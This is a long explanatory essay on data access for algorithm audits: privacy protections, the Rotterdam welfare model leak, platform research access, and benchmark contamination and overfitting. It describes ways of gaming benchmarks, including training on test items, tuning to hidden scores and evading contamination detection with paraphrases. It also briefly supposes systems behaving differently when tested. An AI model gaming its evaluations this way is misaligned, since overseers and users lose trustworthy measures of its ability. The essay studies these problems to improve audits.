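Suppose a city publishes the records of its welfare recipients without their names. One row describes a 26-year-old woman with three children who speaks Tigrinya and moved into her home in the northern district 212 days ago. A neighbour may know all of this. If only one row fits, the neighbour can tell that it is hers, which is called re-identification, and can then read the rest of it, including her debts and her caseworker's opinion of her.

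A man who finds a record that matches his neighbour can be certain it is hers only if he knows that she is in the file, or that nobody else in the city fits the description. A small random sample therefore gives people some protection. A file of everyone who applied for a particular job gives much less, because friends and colleagues often know who applied.

Every extra field makes a unique match more likely. Ten districts, two sexes, 50 ages and five family sizes make 5,000 combinations. In a file of 10,000 people, each combination would have two people on average, and many would have only one. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, note that removing direct identifiers is widely recognised as insufficient for releasing sensitive data publicly.

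Audits need some of the most sensitive data about people, such as their race and disabilities. Zaccour and colleagues cite research showing that guessing these from other information is unreliable. They estimate that an auditor needs at least several hundred people in each group, even when the data are good. A file may contain only five disabled Black women over 50, too few to calculate a reliable rate and so few that each is easy to recognise.

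ProPublica could publish its COMPAS data partly because Florida had already made the underlying records public. Most auditors of hiring or welfare systems do not have that option.

### What simple protections do to an audit

An organisation can leave out fields that the auditor does not need. If the file already contains the tool's decisions, removing addresses will not change any group's selection rate, but the auditor can no longer check whether addresses explain a gap between groups. If the auditor has to run the tool on the records, a missing input may also change the scores.

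Coarsening replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age band instead of a date of birth, so that more people have the same values in the data. The bands have to suit the audit. US age discrimination law protects workers from the age of 40, so an auditor who receives a band of 35 to 44 can't tell which people in it the law protects. A band can also include people on both sides of a model's cut-off. For this reason, journalists at Lighthouse Reports used exact values when they tested a welfare model in Rotterdam that split people at exact points.

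Suppression means hiding results for groups below a certain size, as under the 2% rule in New York City's hiring audits. Readers can sometimes work out the hidden results from the rest of the table. Suppose a table shows that a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants, including 30 of 60 white applicants and 15 of 37 Black applicants, and hides the only other group. Subtraction shows that this group had three people and that the tool rejected all of them. To prevent this, the publisher must also hide another group or the totals. Either way, readers learn nothing about how the tool treats the smallest groups.

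Synthetic data are records of artificial people, generated by a program that has learned statistical patterns from the real records. An auditor can analyse them in as many ways as real records, but the results are only as good as the patterns the program learned. If a tool flags 70% of one group and 50% of another, but the program learns only that it flags about 60% overall, the synthetic records will show both groups being flagged at about the same rate. Synthetic records can also carry some risk of re-identification if they are too close to the originals.

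### Differential privacy in numbers

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about whether any one person is in the data. The publisher adds random noise to the result so that, for any person and any possible output,

P(output with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it),

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects people more. At ε = 0.1, including someone's record can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely.

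The publisher can protect a count by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 people at ε = 0.1. The table shows how this noise affects a selection rate if the group's size is public and the publisher adds noise only to the number selected.

| ε | Standard deviation of the count | Effect on the rate in a group of 40 | Effect on the rate in a group of 4,000 |
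|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 people | 35 points | 0.35 points |
| 0.5 | 2.8 people | 7 points | 0.07 points |
| 1 | 1.4 people | 3.5 points | 0.035 points |

If a tool selects 20 people from a group of 40, the true rate is 50%. With noise added at ε = 0.1, the published rate would be below 15% or above 85% about a quarter of the time. If the tool selects 2,000 people from a group of 4,000, the same noise would normally leave the published rate between 49% and 51%.

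Selection rates also vary by chance. If each person has a 50% chance of selection, the rate in a group of n people has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, or about 8 percentage points for 40 people. At ε = 0.1, the privacy noise is smaller than this variation once a group has more than about 800 people. The noise therefore has little effect on an audit of a large group but can make a small group's rate useless.

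Each new result about the same people weakens their privacy protection. If a publisher releases ten counts that all include the same woman, each with ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the whole set is ε = 1, which is weaker. Without a limit on the total ε, someone could request the same count many times and average out the noise. The publisher therefore has to plan which figures to release, and an auditor who later thinks of a better question may not get an answer.

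### How far protected data mislead auditors

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to measure how much these protections matter. They built two prediction tools, audited them with good data, and repeated the audits with worse data.

One tool used records of 25,835 people to predict whether people released on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. For this tool, the simulated auditors compared Black and white people. The other tool used survey records of 221,702 low-income people in New York State to predict who had public health insurance. There, the auditors compared white people with a combined group of Black and Native American people.

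Zaccour and colleagues trained each tool on 70% of the records and audited it on the other 30%. For parole, they measured the difference between the groups in the share of people predicted to reoffend. For insurance, they averaged the differences in false positive and true positive rates. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the data and calculated a 95% range for each measure. They then checked how often audits with worse data produced figures within that range.

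Both tools had fairly small racial gaps. To see whether auditors would detect large ones, Zaccour and colleagues also created versions in which they relabelled 95% of the people with a positive prediction as members of the disadvantaged group.

One study compared three kinds of access for auditors. In the most restricted, the auditor received only counts of an AI tool's right and wrong predictions for each group. Even these counts can be useful. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such counts to examine a childcare benefit fraud algorithm, and its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

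The counts remained useful after Zaccour and colleagues added noise. When they used all the audit records and set ε to 0.5, every estimate fell within the original range. The results became unreliable mainly when ε was below 0.05 or the sample was smaller than about 5,000 people. Even with 1,000 people, noise at ε = 0.5 or above was very unlikely to lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion.

In the second arrangement, auditors received individual records with the tool's predictions, or could run the tool themselves. In the third, they received records but had neither the predictions nor access to the tool, so they had to train an imitation of it from a description of how it worked. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the two tools, with small and large gaps.

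| Change to the individual records | Estimates within the original range, with predictions | Estimates within the original range, without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor receives 30% of the records | 64–72% | 65–70% |
| Auditor receives 3% of the records | 18–24% | 19–26% |
| Least important input missing | 12–93% | Under 1% to 66% |
| 1% of values in the top five inputs missing, for the disadvantaged group only | 49–95% | Under 1% to 65% |
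| Synthetic records replace real ones (three generators) | Under 1% to 7% | Under 1% to 8% |

This is a strict test, since an estimate can fall outside the range and still lead to the right conclusion. Some audits with small samples still got the direction of the disparity wrong. In the parole case, the tool predicted reoffending about 7 percentage points more often for Black people, but it appeared harsher on white people in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in a quarter of samples of 500.

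Missing inputs are harder for an auditor to notice than a small sample, because an auditor who does not know which inputs the tool uses cannot tell that one is absent. Losing an important input could make a large gap look much smaller or disappear.

Synthetic data did worst. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators, and data from one of them, PrivBayes, always made the tool appear to treat the groups equally, however large the real gap was. The others reproduced some of the difference between the versions with small and large gaps, but all underestimated the gaps. An organisation could therefore give an auditor synthetic data in good faith and have a discriminatory tool pass the audit.

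The large gaps were artificial, and real discrimination might leave patterns that a generator learns more easily. But the generators also did badly on the records with unchanged race labels. The study covers only two tools, each making a yes-or-no prediction about two groups. Tools that give several ratings, or audits that combine race with sex or disability, would probably need more data.

Zaccour and colleagues recommend that organisations publish noisy counts by default, after consulting independent researchers about which groups to include. Publishers should state the sample size and ε so readers can judge the figures. Auditors also need access to real individual records, and whoever prepares those records should document how they protected them. Synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness tests.

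The plain-language summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) says that people should take an alarming audit seriously even if its data are incomplete, because incomplete data tend to hide disparities. Most of the paper's results support this, but when the tool treated both groups equally and values were missing only for the disadvantaged group, the audits exaggerated the disparity. An organisation accused on the basis of incomplete records should therefore be able to respond by giving access to the complete ones.

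### The case for constructed data

Many organisations never collect their customers' or applicants' race, so they have no complete records to release. *Beyond Internal Data* (2024), a workshop paper, proposes combining separate datasets to create artificial records that include the missing information. It reports that fairness measures calculated from these records agree with those from real data, and recommends the method where real data are limited.

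This does not necessarily contradict Zaccour and colleagues, who tested other generators on other data. But it means a lot depends on how well the combined datasets capture the link between race and everything the tool uses. Suppose an employer knows its applicants' postcodes and career gaps, and a census gives the racial make-up of each postcode. Together, the two sources can show that career gaps are more common in mostly Black areas, but not whether Black applicants have more career gaps than their white neighbours. A tool that penalises gaps may therefore look fairer than it is.

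Constructed data can still be useful for a first test, for example before a vendor has any customers. Before relying on constructed data for a verdict, an auditor would want to compare them with real records for the same kind of tool and population. If those records exist, it is usually better to give the auditor access to them.

### What journalists did with Rotterdam's records

In Rotterdam, journalists obtained the real records by accident. From 2017 the city used a model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year, the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. The model's 315 inputs included age, sex, languages and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city suspended the model in 2021.

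Lighthouse Reports (2023) and its partners made more than 100 public records requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city to give them the model. It also provided the source code, the list of inputs and internal evaluations, but refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of histograms showing how common each value of an input was. The journalists found rows of the training data in the page's code. The rows did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed the leak, said it should not have happened and asked them to delete the data.

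Judging by Lighthouse Reports' figures, the file described about 12,700 people. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative file would have included about 880. Those 52 would be among the easiest to re-identify. Their small number is also a reason to distrust the model, because age affected its scores more than any other input and it was trained on very few young people.

The real rows let the journalists run a controlled test. They made two copies of the file, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran the model on both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to be scored high-risk as people with good Dutch. The histograms alone would not have been enough for these tests, because they showed each input separately and the model scored combinations of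 inputs. If the journalists had invented people to score, they would not have known how common each combination was.

Even with the leaked data, the journalists could not calculate error rates, because the city refused, again on privacy grounds, to reveal which people in the file its investigators had found to have broken the rules. The journalists could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether it wrongly flagged women more often.

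The journalists immediately moved the data to a secure location and restricted access. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, they decided to keep the data for the analysis and delete them after publication. EU data protection law has exemptions for journalism. They published their method and results for every input, but not the real file. Their main story illustrated the findings with a sample of 1,000 people's scores, each altered slightly so that nobody could recognise a person by an exact score.

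They also offered a synthetic copy of the file to anyone who wanted to repeat the work. Its overall similarity score was 86%, but it reverses one of the simpler results. The model flagged women slightly more often than men in the real records, but men slightly more often than women in the synthetic ones. The controlled test still finds that being a woman raises the score. Someone who checked only the simple comparison might wrongly accuse the journalists of a mistake, and the journalists could not use the original data to settle the dispute once they had deleted it.

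The journalists' compromise was reasonable. Readers could judge the model without seeing anyone's personal history, and the city accepted the overall findings, which matched its own tests. Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines* says that Rotterdam later abandoned plans to build a replacement. But the people in the file had no say in this, and their privacy depended on the care of whoever happened to find the data. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that the public did not get a full picture of the model until six years after its introduction. Journalists who investigate other systems cannot count on a similar leak.

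### Secure rooms and remote queries

Vetted access gives outsiders a legal way to do what the journalists in Rotterdam did. If outsiders work in a secure room or on a secure remote system, staff check each table before releasing it, for example to remove a row that describes a single person. Researchers can still look for errors in the data, try different groupings and follow up on unexpected results.

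Alternatively, the organisation keeps the records and runs the auditor's queries itself, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who examined Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports suggested that other public bodies could copy the arrangement, but warned that it was slow and that a city could supply wrong or invented figures. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely matched internal reports.

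Checking an organisation's data against its own reports gives limited protection, since the same organisation produced both. The organisation could also mislead an auditor with genuine records alone. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The organisation could give the auditor records for 200 men and 200 women, choosing 80 successful and 120 rejected applicants from each group. Every record would be real, but the sample would show a selection rate of 40% for both sexes. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the sample or compare it with totals from another source.

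Noise can also protect people when auditors send queries remotely. Zaccour and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which LinkedIn and Dailymotion returned differentially private figures so that auditors could evaluate their recommendation systems. The auditors still depended on the companies to cooperate and to allow enough different queries.

### When the audited company controls access

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to data for studying risks to society. It does not cover hiring tools or welfare systems, but it shows what can go wrong when the law requires access. Under Article 40(12), platforms must provide data that are already publicly accessible. Article 40 also gives vetted researchers access to non-public data. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the Act's rules allow these researchers to request performance figures, training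 data and source code.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, examined the access to public data that Meta and TikTok provide through research interfaces. They used two test accounts to collect more than 4,000 recommended posts, one on Instagram, which Meta owns, before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They saved everything the platforms sent to the accounts' browsers and then looked for the same posts through the research interfaces.

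Researchers could retrieve about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts. Information about the posts was also missing. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields, but Meta's research interface supplied only 100. An earlier comparison by other researchers found 186 fields on TikTok's website and 32 in its research interface. Some of the missing fields may be trivial, but others appeared to show whether the platform had limited a post's reach or attached a warning. Researchers need this information to study how a platform treats harmful posts.

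The Instagram figure mostly reflects a rule that Meta has since changed. For much of the study period, researchers got full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, a cut-off that would exclude 49% of the posts the test account saw. Meta lowered the cut-off to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. The latest cut-off would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts. This is a large improvement, but it also shows how much Meta's definition of public data can affect what researchers find. If a hiring vendor similarly gave auditors records only from its largest customers, the auditors might never see how its tool works at small firms.

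Many of TikTok's missing posts had probably disappeared from the platform itself. By 4 March 2025, 23% of the posts shown to the test account were deleted or otherwise unavailable. Only 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. A user who deletes a post has a good reason to want it removed from research files too. But a platform may have removed a post because it was harmful, and then researchers can no longer study how many people saw it.

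Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. TikTok's terms require them to refresh their data at least every 30 days. These rules protect people who change their minds about a post, but a second team may be unable to repeat an analysis on the same data. Both companies also restrict which software researchers can use, limit how many requests they can make, and review results before researchers take them out of the secure system. TikTok also asks to see publications in advance.

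The study used only two accounts, both run from Switzerland and set up to follow politics, so the percentages may differ for other users. Whatever the exact percentages, a researcher who used only the official data could not have measured the gap. Bekavac and Mayer had to collect posts outside the official interfaces, which the platforms' terms restrict, and compare them with the official data.

The European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers enough access, and has preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok broke Article 40(12). Bekavac and Mayer want the law to define public data more broadly and to let researchers collect such data independently, with safeguards such as registered accounts.

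### What makes access independent

An audited organisation may need to check a report for personal data and confidential information before publication, but it should not be able to block findings, choose which results leave the secure room, or keep delaying its review. A regulator or another outside body could instead check the results for privacy risks and settle disputes about trade secrets by a fixed deadline. Auditors should be free to publish their method and to say which data they asked for but did not receive.

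Other teams must be able to repeat an audit. The hiring software company pymetrics gave up any veto over the study of its records, but the researchers still had to delete the records. An outside body could instead keep a secure copy of the exact data for a fixed period and give access on the same terms to other qualified teams, including critics of the original audit. This would keep personal data on file for longer, so the period should be limited and the copy should contain only the fields needed to repeat the audit.

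An auditor also needs a way to check that the organisation has supplied complete data. For a hiring tool, the auditor could compare the number of records from the vendor with the number of applications employers received, or find volunteers who applied for jobs and check whether their records are in the file. If a file the vendor describes as complete has records for only 70 of 100 volunteers, the auditor has reason to question every selection rate calculated from it.

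## Published benchmarks and systems tuned to them

A benchmark made of invented résumés contains nobody's personal data, so its author could publish every item without harming anyone's privacy. Vendors could then prepare for the test, but studies of heavily used benchmarks suggest that this rarely has much effect on which system scores best. Such preparation is a bigger problem for an auditor who must decide whether a system's error rate is acceptable. If the test is kept hidden, though, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes.

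### How a known test loses value

Contamination lets a system recall answers instead of working them out. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained small language models on public test items. One of them, a version of BART, scored 92% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, because it had learned the answers, though it had learned very little medicine. GPT-4o, the best model on the public leaderboard used for comparison, scored 86%. Contamination can also be accidental, because developers train language models on text from the web, where copies of public benchmarks are common.

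A vendor can tune its system to a benchmark even when the test items are hidden, as long as it gets its scores back. It submits many versions of the system and keeps the one that scores best. Some of that version's lead will be luck, which will not carry over to new cases.

A vendor can also pass a benchmark by fixing only what it measures. If a benchmark varies only the names on résumés, the vendor can make its tool ignore names. The tool will then pass, even if it still marks down applicants who mention a women's sports club. Keeping the test items secret does not prevent this if the vendor knows what kind of test to expect. For the same reason, the better results in the *Gender Shades* re-audit, which used posed portraits, could not show that face recognition had improved.

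One entry in a 2026 contest shows how a system can come to fit a test rather than serve its purpose. Contestants had to measure muscles in ultrasound images, including the length of the muscle's fibre bundles. In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, Kooklan (2026) explains that his program pulled each length estimate towards 93 mm, a value he chose because it improved his score. He describes the result as an estimator for the contest's labels and not a measurement of anyone's anatomy, which is what a doctor with an unusual patient would want.

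A party who knows about a test may also behave differently under it than in normal use.

### Tuning by score alone

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no items and a program answers them by tossing a coin. Its expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If 1,000 such programs take the test, the best one will score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, or about 55%. Its expected score on new items would still be 50%.

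| Programs that guess at random | Expected best score, 100 items | Expected best score, 1,000 items | Expected best score, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 62% | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 55.1% | 51.6% |

A developer who combines the guesses can do much better than this. About 500 of the 1,000 programs will score above 50% on the 1,000 items, and those programs will average 51.3%. If the developer submits the majority answer of those programs on each item, the expected score is about 71%, because many small advantages add up. The combined program is still guessing, so it would score 50% on new items.

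A vendor that tries hundreds of small adjustments and keeps each one that raises its benchmark score is partly selecting for luck, as if it had submitted random guesses and kept the ones that scored well.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way to limit this in machine learning competitions. Their rule sets a step, η. If the best score so far is R, the organiser announces a new score s only if

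s > R + η,

and rounds it to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the developer just sees R again.

Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best score so far is 52%. Versions that score 49% and 52.7% both get the reply "52%", while one that scores 53.6% gets "54%". The announced score can rise from 50% to 100% in at most 50 steps, however many versions the developer submits. Nearly all programs get the same reply, so the developer cannot tell which ones scored above 50%, and the voting trick no longer works well.

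The Ladder's advantage grows with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt compared it with the method of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, which gave a score for every submission. When submissions increase from 100 to 10,000, the worst-case error of Kaggle's method grows tenfold, while the limit on the Ladder's error grows by only about a quarter. However, the Ladder will not tell a developer about a real improvement of half a point. The organiser also has to choose a sensible step, although Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets it automatically. On real submissions to a Kaggle contest, that version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own.

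The rule can fail, though. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the test has few items. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found that when a benchmark reports several measures, a version can set a record on one combination of them without being the best overall. More versions therefore get a reply, and each reply reveals something about the test.

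Allouah and Duchi built an artificial attacker and tested it on data from four language-model benchmarks, using between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. When the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score, it ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when it saw the separate task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The experiment shows what a determined attacker could do, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

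This matters for audits because a good audit reports results for many groups. A vendor that could request error rates by race, sex and age thousands of times would have plenty of information for tuning its system to the test. One detailed report a year would give it little help with this, so an auditor can limit the number of tests instead of withholding the detail.

### How much tuning distorts scores in practice

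Real contests have usually shown less overfitting than theory suggests they might. Kaggle ranks contestants on a public leaderboard during a contest, then uses different, private test items for the final ranking. According to Allouah and Duchi, a study of more than 100 Kaggle contests found little sign of severe overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, although some contests have large gaps between them.

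Public scores can still mislead individual contestants. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, which drew close to 2,000 participants, the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) explains that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. In the muscle-image contest, Kooklan made 20 late corrections after looking at his scores on 103 public images. Only nine of them had an effect in the same direction on the 206 private images as on the public ones, about as many as expected by chance. This is one entrant's account of one contest, but it suggests that small adjustments based on a small test may not help on other data.

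Researchers have also collected new test photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two old public benchmarks of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of these drops to differences between the old and new photographs. Other researchers cite the same drops as evidence of overfitting. Systems that did better on the old photographs mostly did better on the new ones too, which fits the paper's explanation but does not rule out overfitting that affected all systems about equally.

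Contamination could also distort a ranking if some systems have seen more of the test than others. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for such cases among 47 publicly released language models. They used existing answers to questions from four benchmarks, with each question asked in its original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording, but one that can solve it should do about equally well on both.

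Xiao and Cheng first tried this method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. It detected most of the models trained on the original wording and neither of the two trained only on legitimate material. It missed the models trained on paraphrases, so a vendor could evade it by training on paraphrases. Among the 47 public models, they found contamination that could affect rankings in only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark. Ranking the models on the paraphrases gave almost the same order as the original wording, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. By comparison, one of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places on a set of maths problems.

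The study covers older models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and memorisation may be harder to detect in newer ones. The study also compares each model with the others, so it cannot detect contamination that all of them share. Xiao and Cheng cite earlier reports that contamination raises scores by a few to 20 percentage points, but they did not measure the effect themselves.

### Why a stable ranking does not help every auditor

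A correlation stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. Suppose three hiring tools were all trained on the items of a published benchmark, and an auditor tests them on those items and on new ones.

| Share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published items | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| New items | 14% | 17% | 20% |

An employer choosing between the tools would pick tool A whether it used the published items or the new ones. But if a regulator allows an error rate of at most 10%, tools A and B pass on the published items and all three fail on the new ones. Many questions about accountability are also about whether a tool is accurate enough, since knowing that other tools are worse doesn't help a rejected applicant.

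Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in medicine with *LiveClin*, a benchmark that asks language models about patients described in recent medical journals. They report that GPT-5 handled 45.0% of cases correctly when the cases predated its training cutoff, but nearly 10 percentage points fewer when they were newer. Some of the drop may come from memorised cases and some from changes in medical knowledge. The study cannot separate the two, but either would give a hospital reason to worry.

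A benchmark with a public and a private part can reveal inflated scores even when every vendor has trained on the public items. For *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) wrote 820 reasoning problems, published 615 and kept 205 private. Models' scores on the two parts were close and had a correlation of about 0.97, so both parts rank models in much the same way. All 820 problems were still private when the models took the test, so this result does not show that publishing them was harmless. If a later model does much better on the public part, contamination is a likely reason, and Patel and colleagues plan to flag such models for review.

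### Errors that outsiders found in public tests

When a benchmark is published, other people can correct it. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of brain scans that researchers use to test tumour-detection programs. Reported accuracy on such collections often exceeds 98%.

In the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 test scans (28.8%) are nearly identical to scans in the training set. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 of the test scans to their original source, and for 192 of those, the training set included a different scan of the same patient. Most of a second collection was already in the first, so researchers who trained programs on one and validated them on the other were largely testing them on the same scans used to train them.

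Vangala and colleagues tried the usual remedy, deleting the 460 duplicates and testing again with nine types of program. The scores hardly changed, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the benchmark was sound.

But most of the scans without tumours came from a different source than the scans with them, and the files differed in size and format. A simple program that used only this technical information separated the two kinds of scan with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on scans with tumours and the accuracy on scans without.) The best image-reading program reached 98.9%. Image-reading programs don't use the file information, but they may pick up traces of the source in the image. A high score on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a program can recognise a tumour.

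Vangala and colleagues could find these problems because the scans were public. They released a list of the duplicates and a corrected split into training and test scans. The corrected version still has the difference between sources, and fixing that would require new scans. Openness also contributed to the problems, because people had merged and reposted public collections without keeping track of where the scans came from.

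Audits of public benchmarks can also find that the scoring is too harsh. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix real software bugs, and runs a set of checks on each answer. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as an improved version of an earlier benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop relying on it.

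OpenAI re-examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem could still lose up to 16 percentage points. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The remaining problems may have a lower error rate, because OpenAI examined the ones that models failed most often. It also found that models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions, which would inflate scores. Because these errors affect scores in opposite directions, nobody can work out a model's true ability from its score.

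OpenAI sells models that are tested on SWE-bench Verified, so it had an interest in the result. But others could check its claims against the published problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, has reviewed the problems and labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Who checks a hidden test

If the SWE-bench problems had been secret, a vendor whose correct solutions failed would have seen only a low score and had no way to show that the checks were wrong. A vendor would have the same problem with a hidden hiring benchmark that marks its tool down for preferring the better-qualified candidate.

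The body that owns a hidden test can correct it. NIST, the US standards institute, keeps the photographs for its face recognition tests secret. NIST (2021) said in its report's list of updates that it had removed some images that should never have been in its test sets and had adjusted the results. Outsiders learned of the error because NIST told them, and they have to trust it to find any others.

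NIST does not sell face recognition, which makes it easier to trust with a hidden test. Other owners of hidden tests compete with the developers whose systems they test. Patel and colleagues work for Meta, which holds the private GIM items and has its own model on the leaderboard. There is no sign that Meta's developers have used the items, but a rival cannot verify that they haven't. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, argue more generally that a private benchmark gives its owner sole control over access, items and scoring.

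An owner can let another organization inspect the items in confidence, much as vetted researchers can examine personal records. That organization should be able to publish the number of faulty items it finds without revealing them. It also needs expertise in the subject, because a statistician might notice that two scans are identical, but it takes a doctor to see that the official diagnosis is wrong.

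### Benchmarks of decisions about people

Most of these benchmarks test general ability, but a decision benchmark gives a system two descriptions of a person that differ only in race, sex or age and compares the answers. This method suits language models particularly well because an auditor can give them any résumé or medical case as text.

Suppose an auditor has 500 pairs of résumés that are identical except that one has a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. A tool gives both résumés the same label in 440 pairs. It gives the better label to the résumé with the white name in 40 pairs and to the one with the Black name in 20. If names made no difference, the 60 unequal pairs should split about evenly. The actual split is 2.6 standard deviations from even (20/√60), and luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 100 tests. The auditor can conclude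 that names affect the tool's labels.

An employer's records rarely show so clearly whether names affect scores, because real applicants differ in many ways. But the benchmark does not show what will happen to those applicants. Suppose a tool scores résumés with white names two points higher on average, the two groups are the same size, and scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The effect on applicants would still depend on how many of them the employer interviews.

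| Share of all applicants interviewed | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.59 |

The same two-point gap would pass the four-fifths rule at an employer that interviews half its applicants and fail at one that interviews a tenth. Readers can't work this out if an auditor publishes only the share of pairs with different labels. Publishing the scores for every pair would be more useful.

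How an employer sets up a language model may also affect the result. Patel and colleagues found that a model's settings, such as how long it may reason before answering, affected its score at least as much as the choice of model did. They tested reasoning ability rather than bias, but a bias test could easily give a different result if the model's instructions changed. An auditor should therefore test the model with the settings and instructions the employer uses.

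Paired résumés also miss discrimination that does not depend on the detail they vary. If the tool penalises career gaps, two résumés with the same gap and different names will get the same score, even if the penalty falls mostly on women.

Medical cases need a more careful scoring rule. Changing a patient's age from 25 to 70 should often change the most likely diagnosis, so a benchmark that counted every difference as bias would penalize correct diagnoses. Doctors have to decide for each case whether the changed detail should affect the answer, and readers need to see the cases to check those decisions.

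An auditor can test how well a benchmark predicts decisions in use by comparing tools' benchmark results with employers' records. If tools with large gaps on the benchmark also have low impact ratios for the same jobs, the benchmark is a useful early warning. If not, a good score should not be taken as reassurance about a tool's decisions in use.

### Ways to keep a test useful

Benchmark authors have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

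| Approach | Example | What outsiders can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public method, hidden items | NIST's face recognition tests | The procedure and each developer's results | Outsiders cannot look for faulty items |
| Public and private parts | GIM | Three-quarters of the items | The owner may be a competitor, and the private part can leak |
| Regular renewal | LiveClin | Every item in each edition | Renewal is expensive, and editions may differ in difficulty |
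| Later release of retired items | PeerBench, a proposal by Wohnig and colleagues | Items that are no longer in use | Errors come to light only after people have relied on the scores |

NIST publishes detailed test results while keeping the test items hidden. Its 2019 report used a main collection of 26.6 million photographs that developers could not see, and listed the results by developer. By 2021 NIST accepted one program from each developer every four months. At that rate, submitting 1,000 versions would take a developer more than 300 years, and with millions of photographs chance has little effect on the results anyway. The results are therefore suitable for judging absolute error rates as well as rankings. The approach needs a trusted public body with a very large collection of photographs, and everyone depends on that body to keep running the tests. Biometric Update's *Face Recognition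 Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* reports that NIST once paused its face and iris tests for a system upgrade.

Splitting a benchmark into public and private parts takes less work, but writing good items still takes time. Each GIM problem took about 11 hours of work, and the full set took roughly 9,000. If vendors test on the private part too often, they can use their scores to tune their systems to it, so the benchmark's owner should limit how often they test.

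Wang and colleagues plan to renew LiveClin twice a year. For the first edition, 239 doctors spent about 1,772 hours checking the questions, which cost around $42,000. Each edition stays fresh for only a limited time. The questions come from published case reports, so a recent model may have been trained on those reports even if it wasn't trained on the questions. OpenAI's o3 model wrote and pre-screened the questions, and it was among the best performers on them. The doctors' checks should have removed wrong answers, but not necessarily any advantage o3 had from writing the questions.

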